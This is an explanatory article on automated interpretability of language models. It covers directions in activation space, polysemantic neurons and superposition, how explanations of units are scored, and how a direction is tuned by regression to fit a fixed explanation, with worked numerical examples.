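# Tuning directions in a neural network's activation space to fit automated explanations

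## What is a direction in activation space, and why look beyond single neurons?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks. Training sets a network's millions or billions of numerical weights automatically, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each part does. Doing this by eye is slow, so in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used a language model instead. GPT-4 read passages on which one neuron of an older model, GPT-2, was active, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Most of these explanations predicted the neurons' behaviour badly, so the researchers also tried holding an explanation fixed and adjusting a direction in activation space to match it better. A single neuron is a special case of such a direction.

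### From text to activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention block carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token position separately. Both parts add their output to a running sum called the residual stream, which is the input to the next layer.

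The MLP expands the list of numbers into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry separately, and compresses the result. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron, and its value after the nonlinear function is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron has one activation for every token of every text, and this activation depends on the preceding words as well as the token itself, because attention has already mixed in information from those words.

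### Directions

When a layer with n neurons processes a token x in some text, its n activations form a vector, a(x) = (a₁(x), …, aₙ(x)). This vector is a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis for each neuron. A layer of 512 neurons, for example, has a 512-dimensional activation space.

A direction is a vector θ = (θ₁, …, θₙ) in the same space. Its activation at the token x is the weighted sum

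θᵀa(x) = θ₁a₁(x) + θ₂a₂(x) + … + θₙaₙ(x).

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations 3 and 4 at some token. At that token, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has activation 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The direction (0.8, −0.6) has activation 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, although both neurons are active. The direction (1, 0) has activation 3, the same as the first neuron. In a layer of any size, if θ has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else, then θᵀa(x) = aᵢ(x), so each neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis.

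Doubling θ doubles all its activations but leaves their pattern over the text unchanged, so researchers usually fix the length of θ at one and consider only its direction. They can study many directions at once by stacking them as the rows of a matrix and multiplying a(x) by it. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a 2023 research post, used this method to compare several kinds of unit on equal terms. The identity matrix gives the neurons, a random matrix gives random directions, and a matrix learned from data gives the directions the learning procedure found.

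Like a neuron, a direction yields one number for each token, so a language model can explain it in the same way. One learned unit in that post, a direction followed by a small offset and a ReLU, came from the small language model Pythia-70M. On a passage listing prices in three currencies, its activation was 5.5 at the pound sign, 3.7 at the euro, 4.9 at the dollar, and zero at every digit, full stop and ordinary word. GPT-4 explained it as "the dollar sign symbol", which is close but too narrow.

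It was reasonable to examine an MLP's neurons before other directions in its activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which sets the neurons' axes apart from other directions and makes the network somewhat more likely to align meaningful quantities with them. The paper calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model first assigns to tokens, have no privileged basis. Rotating the whole embedding space and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow would change the axes without changing the model's behaviour.

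### Polysemantic neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. The only short way to describe what this neuron responds to is to list all four. The observation is older than language models of this kind. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it in machine learning to work from 2016 on "multifaceted" neurons, and credits Olah and colleagues with popularising it in 2017 through an image-model neuron that responds to both animal faces and car bodies.

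Neurons that don't fit a single explanation seem to be common. In the same one-layer model, an annotator who did not know which units were neurons rated how well a single hypothesis accounted for each unit. The median neuron scored zero, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis. These ratings came from one member of the research team, who examined a modest sample from a very small model, but results for far more neurons in GPT-2 also suggest this. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's shorter announcement of the work, reports that a little over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, roughly one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where 1 means perfect prediction.

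A low score does not prove that a neuron is polysemantic, however. OpenAI suggested that the neuron might instead represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. The explainer may also have missed the pattern. Some neurons that look polysemantic may respond to only one thing, because, as *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out, the inputs behind an apparent mixture of concepts can share a word form. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may be responding to the spelling, and a measure that counts meanings would then overstate how mixed the neuron is.

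Single neurons can still be useful units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than GPT-2, chooses between singular and plural verbs. About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. This set was as compact as the one they found using directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into a few directions at a time. On a different task, they found small groups of neurons that represent recognisable steps of reasoning, such as going from a city to its state. These results show that a few neurons can carry a behaviour, but not whether each of those neurons has a short description that holds across all kinds of text, which is the harder requirement for an automated explanation.

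### Superposition

The leading account of polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out at length in 2022. In this literature a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean". The hypothesis starts from the assumption that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

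a(x) ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its strength at the token x, and b is a constant vector. If the directions were all at right angles, a layer of n neurons could hold at most n of them. According to the hypothesis, networks represent more than n features by letting the directions overlap slightly.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a two-neuron layer, along directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). If the features have strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, the first neuron's value is f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃ and the second's is (√3/2)(f₂ − f₃). Both neurons mix several features, as they must when there are more features than neurons. Projecting the layer's activation onto the first feature's direction gives f₁ if only the first feature is present. If only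 the second is present, the projection is −½f₂, which a ReLU sets to zero because it is negative. So three features fit in two dimensions without any error, provided that only one is present at a time. If all three are present in equal strength, their vectors cancel and the layer's activation is zero, the same as when no feature is present.

This contamination of one feature's reading by another is called interference, and how much it matters depends on how often the features occur together. Two features that each appear independently on one token in a hundred coincide on one in ten thousand. Most features of text are rare, since most passages have nothing to do with Korean or with HTTP requests. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room for nearly perpendicular directions than the plane does. Shi and colleagues quote a bound showing that, in a layer of 512 neurons, any 4,096 directions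 of length one must include a pair with an overlap (the dot product of the two vectors) of at least 0.04. That overlap corresponds to an angle of more than 87 degrees, so the unavoidable overlap is small.

Elhage and colleagues confirmed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained very small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When the features were rare, the networks stored more of them, with some interference between them. The researchers thought it very unclear how far this carries over to real networks, where nobody knows the list of features in advance. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) later described the evidence for superposition as "ample" in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, though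 the evidence from trained language models still depends on estimates of what their features are.

### Other ways to get a polysemantic neuron

Superposition is one explanation of polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents exactly two features, with values f₁ and f₂, along the perpendicular directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The first neuron's activation is (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and the second's is (f₁ − f₂)/√2, so both neurons respond to both features. There is no superposition, because the layer has no more features than neurons and the feature directions are perpendicular. Projecting the activations onto (1, 1)/√2 therefore recovers f₁ exactly. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that superposition depends on the angles between feature directions, whereas polysemanticity depends on how those directions line up with the neuron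 axes.

Neurons can also become polysemantic by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a 2024 workshop paper, uses theory and experiments to show that this can happen even when a network has plenty of neurons for all its features. The random initial weights happen to tie two features to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the tie.

Bricken and colleagues describe a third way polysemantic neurons can arise, in which mixing features lowers the training loss. Suppose a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the network predicts that token perfectly, but the other three tokens remain equally likely when the neuron is off. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two features, two tokens are equally likely whether it is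 on or off, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives the lower loss. No change of direction can separate the first two features here, because they produce identical activations. In the rotated layer, a change of direction recovers every feature, and under superposition it recovers each feature with some interference.

### Why some other direction may have a short explanation

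When an explainer works on a single neuron, it can change only the explanation, not the neuron. If the neuron adds together four unrelated features, a short explanation will either describe one and miss the other three or be too vague to predict much. A direction that combines many neurons can fit a short explanation better, because its positive and negative weights can cancel the unwanted features and leave only one.

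Bricken and colleagues documented such a direction in their one-layer model. It responds to text in Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens. Arabic script accounts for 81 percent of the tokens on which the direction is active, and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. The direction has weights of magnitude at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and its three largest weights are all negative. The researchers checked the 20 most strongly activating texts for every neuron and found Arabic script in only one text, for one neuron. The neuron whose activity best matched the direction responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The Arabic direction would therefore be "effectively invisible" to someone inspecting the layer neuron by neuron. This example shows that a direction can have a plain description that fits no single neuron. It does not by itself establish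 superposition, since rotating a layer would also hide its features from a neuron-by-neuron search.

Such directions are rare among the infinitely many available. In a 512-dimensional space with 512 features at right angles to one another, the squared overlaps of any direction of length one with these features add up to 1. A random direction has an average squared overlap of 1/512 with each feature, or a typical overlap of about 0.04, so it usually responds only weakly to any one of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain both random and learned directions in the residual stream of a small model. The learned directions scored clearly better in the early layers, but their advantage shrank to very little by the last. Finding a useful direction therefore requires some kind of search.

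Bills and colleagues use the explanation to guide that search. One of them, Leo Gao, contributed the idea and the experiments. The goal is to find a direction θ and a short explanation that fit each other, so that a language model given only the explanation and the text can predict θᵀa(x) at each token. Neither is known at the start, and the method alternates between them, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) outline in *Automated Interpretability*. An explainer writes an explanation of the current direction, an optimiser adjusts the direction so that θᵀa(x) better matches the values predicted from that explanation, and the two steps repeat.

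## How is an explanation given a score?

An explanation score measures how well a language model can predict a unit's activations from only the explanation and the text. William Saunders devised the scheme for OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 was both the explainer, which wrote the explanation, and the simulator, which used it to predict the unit's activations on other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

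### Collecting texts and writing the explanation

In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts of GPT-2's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they selected the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. They gave these to the explainer as a list, with each line containing a token, a tab and the activation rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. The prompt also contained worked examples for other neurons.

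This format takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone, and the average prompt was 2,338 tokens long. Lee and colleagues tried showing the plain text followed by a list of its most strongly activating tokens, which cut the prompt to 959 tokens. With GPT-4 as the explainer, scores did not differ significantly between the two formats.

*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, the replication on Pythia-70M, followed nearly the same steps. It took one 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, kept the 20 fragments on which a unit was most active, and showed GPT-4 five of them. Using one fragment per document keeps the examples varied, since several fragments of the same article might suggest a pattern that has more to do with the article than with the unit. The replication ranked fragments by their average activation rather than their peak, which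 favours units that stay active throughout a passage.

### Predicting the activations

The simulator's prompt states that a neuron looks for a particular thing in a short document and that most activations will be 0. It then gives some worked examples, followed by the explanation and a new text. The new text has one token per line, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation.

A single pass through the prompt gives predictions for the whole text, without the simulator having to generate anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at every position in the text it reads. Wherever the prompt has "unknown", the researchers could therefore look up the probability the simulator assigned to each number from 0 to 10.

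If pₖ is the probability of the number k, the simulated activation at the token x is the expected value

s(x) = (0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + 10·p₁₀) / (p₀ + p₁ + … + p₁₀).

The division is necessary because much of the probability may go to other words, including "unknown". Suppose the simulator gives probability 0.10 to the number 0, 0.06 to 8, 0.04 to 10, and the remaining 0.80 to words that are not numbers. The simulated activation is (0.48 + 0.40)/0.20 = 4.4. This value reflects uncertainty about whether the unit is silent or strongly active, since the simulator gave no probability to 4 or 5.

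### Correlating predictions with activations

Let aᵢ be the real activation at token i and sᵢ the simulated one, with means ā and s̄ over all the tokens of all the scoring texts. The explanation score is the Pearson correlation

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²].

The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, 0 when there is no linear relation, and negative when the two move in opposite directions.

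This small example is based on the currency unit from Pythia-70M, which GPT-4 explained too narrowly as the dollar sign. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| | paid | £ | 5 | or | $ | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Real minus its mean (2) | −2 | 4 | −2 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| Simulated minus its mean (1.5) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
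| Product of the two differences | 3 | −6 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 3 |

The products add up to 36. The squared differences add up to 48 for the real activations and 67.5 for the simulated ones, so r = 36/√(48 × 67.5) ≈ 0.63. If the explanation had been "currency symbols" and the simulator had predicted 9 at both signs, r would be 1. The real unit had a top-and-random score of 0.38 with the dollar explanation, and the replication's author thought a broader explanation would have scored higher.

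In the improved version, every nonzero prediction is 9 where the real activation is 6, yet the score is perfect. This is because multiplying all the predictions by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change the correlation r. This is convenient, because the simulator's range of 0 to 10 is arbitrary and each neuron has its own range. However, an explanation can get a perfect score without predicting how large the activations are.

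The square of r is the share of the variance in the real activations that the predictions account for when scaled and shifted to fit best. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64 percent of the variance, and a score of 0.3 to 9 percent. If the predictions or the activations are the same at every token, r is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

### Which texts to score on

The same explanation can score very differently depending on the texts used to test it. Random texts best represent what a unit does in ordinary use, but most neurons are rarely active, so a handful of random texts may contain hardly any activity to predict. Covering the activity well would take hundreds of texts per unit. Researchers therefore usually mix strongly activating texts with random ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes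 this as a way to reduce variance with little computation, while introducing some bias.

Polysemantic neurons are another reason to mix top-activating and random texts. There may be no short explanation that fits such a neuron on all texts, but one might still fit its strongest activations. Atkinson and Feucht explain that the top-and-random score let OpenAI test the method as though polysemantic neurons were already a solved problem. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the score uses ten texts, five top-activating and five random. Five random texts seldom include a counterexample to an explanation that is too broad.

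On a mix of top texts and random ones, an explanation can score well by distinguishing the two kinds, even if it predicts none of the variation within either. Suppose a direction has activations 8, 10, 8, 10 on four tokens of a top text and 0, 2, 0, 2 on four tokens of a random text. A simulator that predicts 5 throughout the top text and 0 throughout the random text gets a correlation of 0.97, although it misses all the variation between tokens within each text.

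In the replication, directions learned from data in the residual stream of Pythia-70M had an average top-and-random score no higher than that of the stream's own coordinate axes. But when the top texts and the random texts were scored separately, the learned directions scored higher than every alternative on both. Some of the axes stayed active throughout passages made up mostly of numbers, and an explanation such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" was enough to pick out those passages.

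How the random texts are drawn can also affect the score. The replication used only random fragments in which the unit's activation varied, because r is undefined for a fragment scored alone if the activation is constant. For a unit that is inactive on most text, this selects fragments that contain something it responds to. These fragments resemble the top fragments more than unfiltered ones would, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart and can lower the mixed score.

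### How GPT-2's neurons scored

OpenAI applied the pipeline to every MLP neuron of GPT-2 XL, 6,400 in each of 48 layers, and most of the explanations scored poorly. Huang and colleagues report that about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 percent, scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht report an average top-and-random score of 0.147 in layer 10. A correlation of that size accounts for about 2 percent of the variance.

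Lee and colleagues got a similar result when they rescored a sample with a cheaper simulator, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. With GPT-4 as the explainer and OpenAI's original prompt, ten random neurons from each layer averaged 0.12. They also drew ten neurons per layer from those that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, and these averaged only 0.23. The weaker simulator probably accounts for part of the drop. Selection may also contribute, because some neurons chosen for a high score on ten texts will have scored well by chance.

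Scores fell in later layers, and most of the 1,000 best-explained neurons were in the early ones. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain, which could be why the technique worked worse on larger models. But when Paulo and colleagues scored sparse autoencoder features in newer models, using measures that need less computation, the first few layers had the lowest scores and the scores were roughly constant after that.

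A poor simulator can also cause a low score. Atkinson and Feucht note that simulators improve with size, but that even the best in OpenAI's study did worse than people at the same task. OpenAI also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, in case the explainer was producing wordings that helped the simulator but meant little to a human reader. A stricter test replaces the network's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how the network's output changes, but it took too much computation for routine use.

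OpenAI released the activations and explanations, including random texts and texts from several activation levels for each neuron. Its notes on the data, reproduced by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, describe a mistake discovered in August 2023. The researchers had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different nonlinear function from the original. In GPT-2 Small, the median error in an activation was 0.009 and the 99.9th percentile was 0.17, so the mistake is unlikely to explain the generally low scores.

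### Cheaper scores: detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive. Scoring one explanation on 20 texts of 64 tokens costs about 30 US cents with GPT-4 as the simulator, according to Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the units of language models. At that price, scoring one explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $92,000. Reading all the predictions from a single prompt requires the probabilities of tokens in the prompt, which providers of the leading closed models stopped supplying. Without them, the simulator has to predict one token at a time, which costs several times as much.

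In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI proposed an easier test, which treats an explanation as a classifier that should separate texts on which the unit is active from texts on which it is not. Suppose a unit responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has high recall because it matches every activating text, but low precision because it also matches many texts on which the unit is inactive. The explanation "stop after don't" has high precision but lower recall, because it misses the texts with "won't".

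**Detection** tests an explanation on whole texts. EleutherAI sorted a unit's activating texts by activation strength into ten equal groups, took five from each, and added 20 random texts that did not activate the unit. The scorer, a language model, received the explanation and a mixed batch of five texts at a time, and predicted which should activate the unit. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on the activating texts and its accuracy on the non-activating texts. A scorer that labels every text as activating gets 50 percent, however many texts of each kind there are.

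**Fuzzing** tests whether the explanation identifies which tokens activate the unit. Every text activates the unit. The researchers put markers around certain words in each text and asked the scorer whether the marking was correct. For a unit that responds to idioms, a correct marking might enclose "over the moon", and a wrong one would enclose words elsewhere in the sentence. EleutherAI used 70 texts per unit, with 50 marked correctly and 20 marked on randomly chosen tokens that did not activate the unit.

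Using both tests can reveal what is wrong with an explanation. An explanation that names the right token but not the required context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the token is common. Detection does not penalise an explanation that describes the right kind of text but the wrong word in it.

Paulo and colleagues, who developed the same methods further, estimated what each would cost for 100,000 units with 100 texts per unit:

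| Method | Input tokens per unit | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, whole text at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

EleutherAI estimated the cost of explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

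Detection and fuzzing take less compute than simulation and agree with it reasonably well. In EleutherAI's tests, their average had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well explanations fitted 700 texts, covering 81 units, and compared the rankings. Fuzzing matched the human ranking best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Simulation is therefore not clearly the better measure, even with the extra compute. However, EleutherAI found that its scorer was very poor at recognising wrongly marked texts, so a good fuzzing score may come mostly from accepting the correct ones.

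Paulo and colleagues tried two further methods that don't involve asking a direct question. One measures how much more the explanation helps a language model predict the words of texts that activate the unit than the words of texts that don't. The other uses a small embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, and checks whether the explanation's vector is closer to those of the activating texts. Scoring 100,000 units with the embedding method would cost only about $50, but for both methods the rank correlation between scores and human ratings was little more than 0.3.

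These yes-or-no methods all suit the features of sparse autoencoders, which are exactly zero on most text, so knowing whether a feature is active accounts for most of its variation. For a plain direction θ, the weighted sum θᵀa(x) is almost never exactly zero. To use detection on it, a researcher must first choose a threshold above which the direction counts as active.

### Measures in current use

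Simulation is still used. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared it with detection, fuzzing and purity for sparse autoencoder features. The researchers scored detection and fuzzing by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. For purity, a language model rates from 0 to 2 how well natural texts match the explanation, and the score is higher when the matching texts are more concentrated among the unit's strongest activations. Most of these scores changed considerably when they drew a different sample of texts.

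Human judges still score explanations too, but they are usually shown only the texts with the highest activations. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, criticises this practice.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests 18 measures for scoring explanations. A sound measure should give a lower score when an explanation's predictions lose some of their correct positives or gain false ones. Five measures passed both checks: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), intersection over union (the overlap between predicted and real activity), and the area under the precision-recall curve. The AUC that van der Ben and colleagues used for detection and fuzzing is not one of the five.

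Only some measures can guide the tuning of a direction θ, because gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly with θ. Correlation is one such measure. The simulated activations depend only on the explanation and the text, so a researcher can compute them once and reuse them for any number of candidate directions. With the simulated activations fixed, the score depends on θ only through the activations θᵀa(x) and, as Atkinson and Feucht point out, is differentiable. Cosine similarity, which is the same formula without subtracting the means, would also work, but adding a constant to the activations changes it.

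θ affects detection and fuzzing accuracy only by changing which texts and tokens count as active. A small change in θ usually doesn't change those labels, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Purity has the same problem because it depends only on the order of the activations. The scorer's probability that a text activates the unit could still serve as a fixed target, as simulated activations do, but detection would give only one value per text, while simulation gives one per token.

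## How is a direction tuned to fit its explanation?

Leo Gao's algorithm alternates between an explanation step, in which the explainer rewrites the explanation, and a direction step, in which an optimiser adjusts the direction. Work on single neurons uses only the explanation step.

### The algorithm

As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the algorithm starts from a random direction θ. In each round, as for a neuron, the explainer first describes the top texts of θ, and the simulator predicts an activation s(x) for each token of the scoring texts. The optimiser then holds these predictions fixed and changes θ so that θᵀa(x) correlates better with them.

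For neurons, OpenAI ran the subject model (the model under study) on 50,000 texts and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. The researchers had found that these helped the explainer more than random texts did.

The layer's activations a(x) do not depend on θ, so a researcher can change θ without running the subject model again. The researcher stores the activations once and computes those of any new direction as weighted sums of the stored values. For 50,000 texts of 64 tokens and a layer of 6,400 neurons, this requires storing about 20 billion numbers, or 41 gigabytes at two bytes each.

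A random direction rarely has a good short explanation, so the first explanation is usually poor. The algorithm can still use it, because even if the simulated activations have a correlation of only 0.1 with the starting direction, another direction in the layer may match them much better. The direction step searches for that better match. On layer 10, which OpenAI chose for comparison, the procedure reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718.

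### Why the simulated activations stay fixed

Changing θ affects the score directly, by changing the real activations θᵀa(x). It can also affect the score indirectly, by changing the explainer's input and therefore the explanation and the simulated activations. A gradient, the vector of slopes that shows how to change each weight to raise the score fastest, would seem to need both effects. Computing the indirect effect would require differentiating through the explainer and the simulator.

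However, the indirect effect has no useful slope, because the explainer's prompt contains only a selection of texts, with rounded activations. If a small change in θ moves a rescaled activation from 6.80 to 6.81, the prompt still has a 7 at that token. The prompt changes only when a text enters or leaves the selection or a rounded number changes. Otherwise, each possible explanation keeps the same probability as before, even if the explainer chooses its words at random.

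Holding the simulated activations fixed therefore gives the correct slope at almost every θ. It misses the jumps, where the prompt changes and a different explanation becomes likely. The algorithm accounts for these jumps only at the next explanation step.

This also makes the method practical with a language model whose weights are secret, since the optimiser needs the simulator's predictions but not its gradients. It saves money too. EleutherAI's estimate for earlier explanation methods works out at about 13 cents per unit. At that price, taking 1,000 small optimiser steps between explanations costs 13 cents in language-model calls, while rewriting and rescoring the explanation after every step would cost about $130.

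Some later methods train the language model that writes the description and keep the activation fixed. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) mentions one, by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which trains that model end to end to reconstruct the activation it describes. Gao's algorithm instead keeps both language models fixed and trains only θ.

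### The best direction for a fixed explanation

With the simulated activations fixed, the direction step is a standard problem in statistics. Take all averages over the scored tokens, and let āⱼ be the mean activation of neuron j. The solution needs three quantities:

- Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's activations (here a matrix, not a summation sign). Its entry in row j and column k is the average of (aⱼ − āⱼ)(aₖ − āₖ), which is positive if neurons j and k tend to be active together.
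- c is a vector with one entry for each neuron. Its entry cⱼ is the average of (aⱼ − āⱼ)(s − s̄), the covariance of neuron j with the simulated activations.
- σₛ is the standard deviation of the simulated activations.

The activation of θ is a weighted sum of neurons, so its covariance with s is the same weighted sum of the entries of c, namely cᵀθ. Its variance is θᵀΣθ. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the explanation score:

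ρ(θ) = cᵀθ / (σₛ √(θᵀΣθ)).

Differentiating with respect to θ gives the gradient

∇ρ(θ) = [c − βΣθ] / (σₛ √(θᵀΣθ)), where β = cᵀθ / (θᵀΣθ).

The number β is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of s from the direction's activation. The vector Σθ contains each neuron's covariance with that activation. The bracket c − βΣθ is therefore each neuron's covariance with the error s − βθᵀa, the part of the simulated activations that the current direction does not predict. Following the gradient raises the weight of neurons that are active where the direction's prediction is below the simulated activation, and lowers the weight of neurons that are active where it is above.

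At a maximum the gradient is zero, so Σθ must be proportional to c. If Σ has an inverse, this means

θ ∝ Σ⁻¹c.

To check that this is the highest point, define φ = Σ^(1/2)θ, where Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. The formula for the score becomes

ρ = (Σ^(−1/2)c)ᵀφ / (σₛ |φ|).

This is a constant multiplied by the cosine of the angle between φ and the fixed vector Σ^(−1/2)c. It is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so φ ∝ Σ^(−1/2)c and hence θ ∝ Σ⁻¹c. The maximum score is √(cᵀΣ⁻¹c)/σₛ. There are no lower local maxima where gradient ascent could get stuck.

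Fitting s by linear regression, with weights θ and a constant b chosen to minimise the average of (s − b − θᵀa)², also gives θ = Σ⁻¹c. The direction step is thus a regression in which the neurons' activations are the inputs and the simulator supplies the labels. For a layer of 6,400 neurons, one can skip the gradient and solve the 6,400 equations Σθ = c directly, which takes a modern computer seconds.

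The factor Σ⁻¹ lets the solution cancel unwanted features. Suppose f and g are uncorrelated features with variance 1, and the simulated activations match f exactly. Neuron P has activation f + g and neuron Q has activation g. Their covariances with the simulation are c = (1, 0). P alone has a correlation of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with the simulation. The covariance matrix Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and Σ⁻¹c = (1, −1). The best direction is therefore P − Q, which equals f and scores 1. Selecting only neurons correlated with the simulation would exclude Q and miss this direction.

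Because there is only one peak, a direction step that runs to convergence gives a result that depends on the explanation and the scored texts, but not on the previous θ. The random starting direction therefore matters only through the first explanation it leads to. If the optimiser takes just a few steps before the explainer writes a new explanation, θ keeps part of its earlier value and the search moves more gradually.

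### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two polysemantic neurons. Neuron A responds to "violin" and "seven", and neuron B responds to "violin" and "rust". The explanation is "musical instruments", so the simulator predicts 10 at "violin" and 0 elsewhere.

| | violin | seven | rust | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Simulated activation s | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
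| Direction A + B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both neurons have a mean of 1. Subtracting it leaves (1, 1, −1, −1) for A and (1, −1, 1, −1) for B. Each has variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0, so Σ is the identity matrix. The simulated activations have a mean of 2.5, and subtracting it leaves (7.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5), with standard deviation √18.75 ≈ 4.33.

The covariance of A with s is (7.5 − 2.5 + 2.5 + 2.5)/4 = 2.5. By symmetry, B's covariance with s is also 2.5, so c = (2.5, 2.5). Each neuron alone scores 2.5/4.33 ≈ 0.577.

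Now start the direction step at neuron A, with θ = (1, 0). Here β = 2.5 and Σθ = (1, 0), so the gradient is

[(2.5, 2.5) − 2.5 × (1, 0)] / 4.33 = (0, 0.577).

The gradient points entirely towards B, because changing the weight on A would only change the direction's length, which does not affect its correlation. Adding the gradient to θ gives (1, 0.577), which scores 0.789. The gradient at this new point is about (−0.09, 0.16), and adding it raises the score to 0.812. Further steps approach the equal weights given by the formula Σ⁻¹c = (2.5, 2.5), where the score is 5/(4.33 × √2) ≈ 0.816.

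The direction A + B is twice as active at "violin" as at "seven" or "rust", because the meaning that the neurons share adds up while their separate meanings do not. But it is still active on those two unwanted words, and no weights on A and B can remove this activity without weakening the response to "violin". Subtracting 2 and applying a ReLU would leave (2, 0, 0, 0), a perfect match, but the result would no longer be a plain direction.

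### More weights than tokens

If we add a third neuron, C, which responds to "seven" and "rust" with activations (0, 2, 2, 0), the direction A + B − C has activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and scores 1. Four tokens are too few to show that this direction cancels unwanted features, as the method is meant to do. If the explanation had been "the word *the*", with simulated activations (0, 0, 0, 10), the direction −A − B − C would have fit it just as well. Its activations are (−4, −4, −4, 0), which correlate perfectly with the simulation even though none of the three neurons is active at "the".

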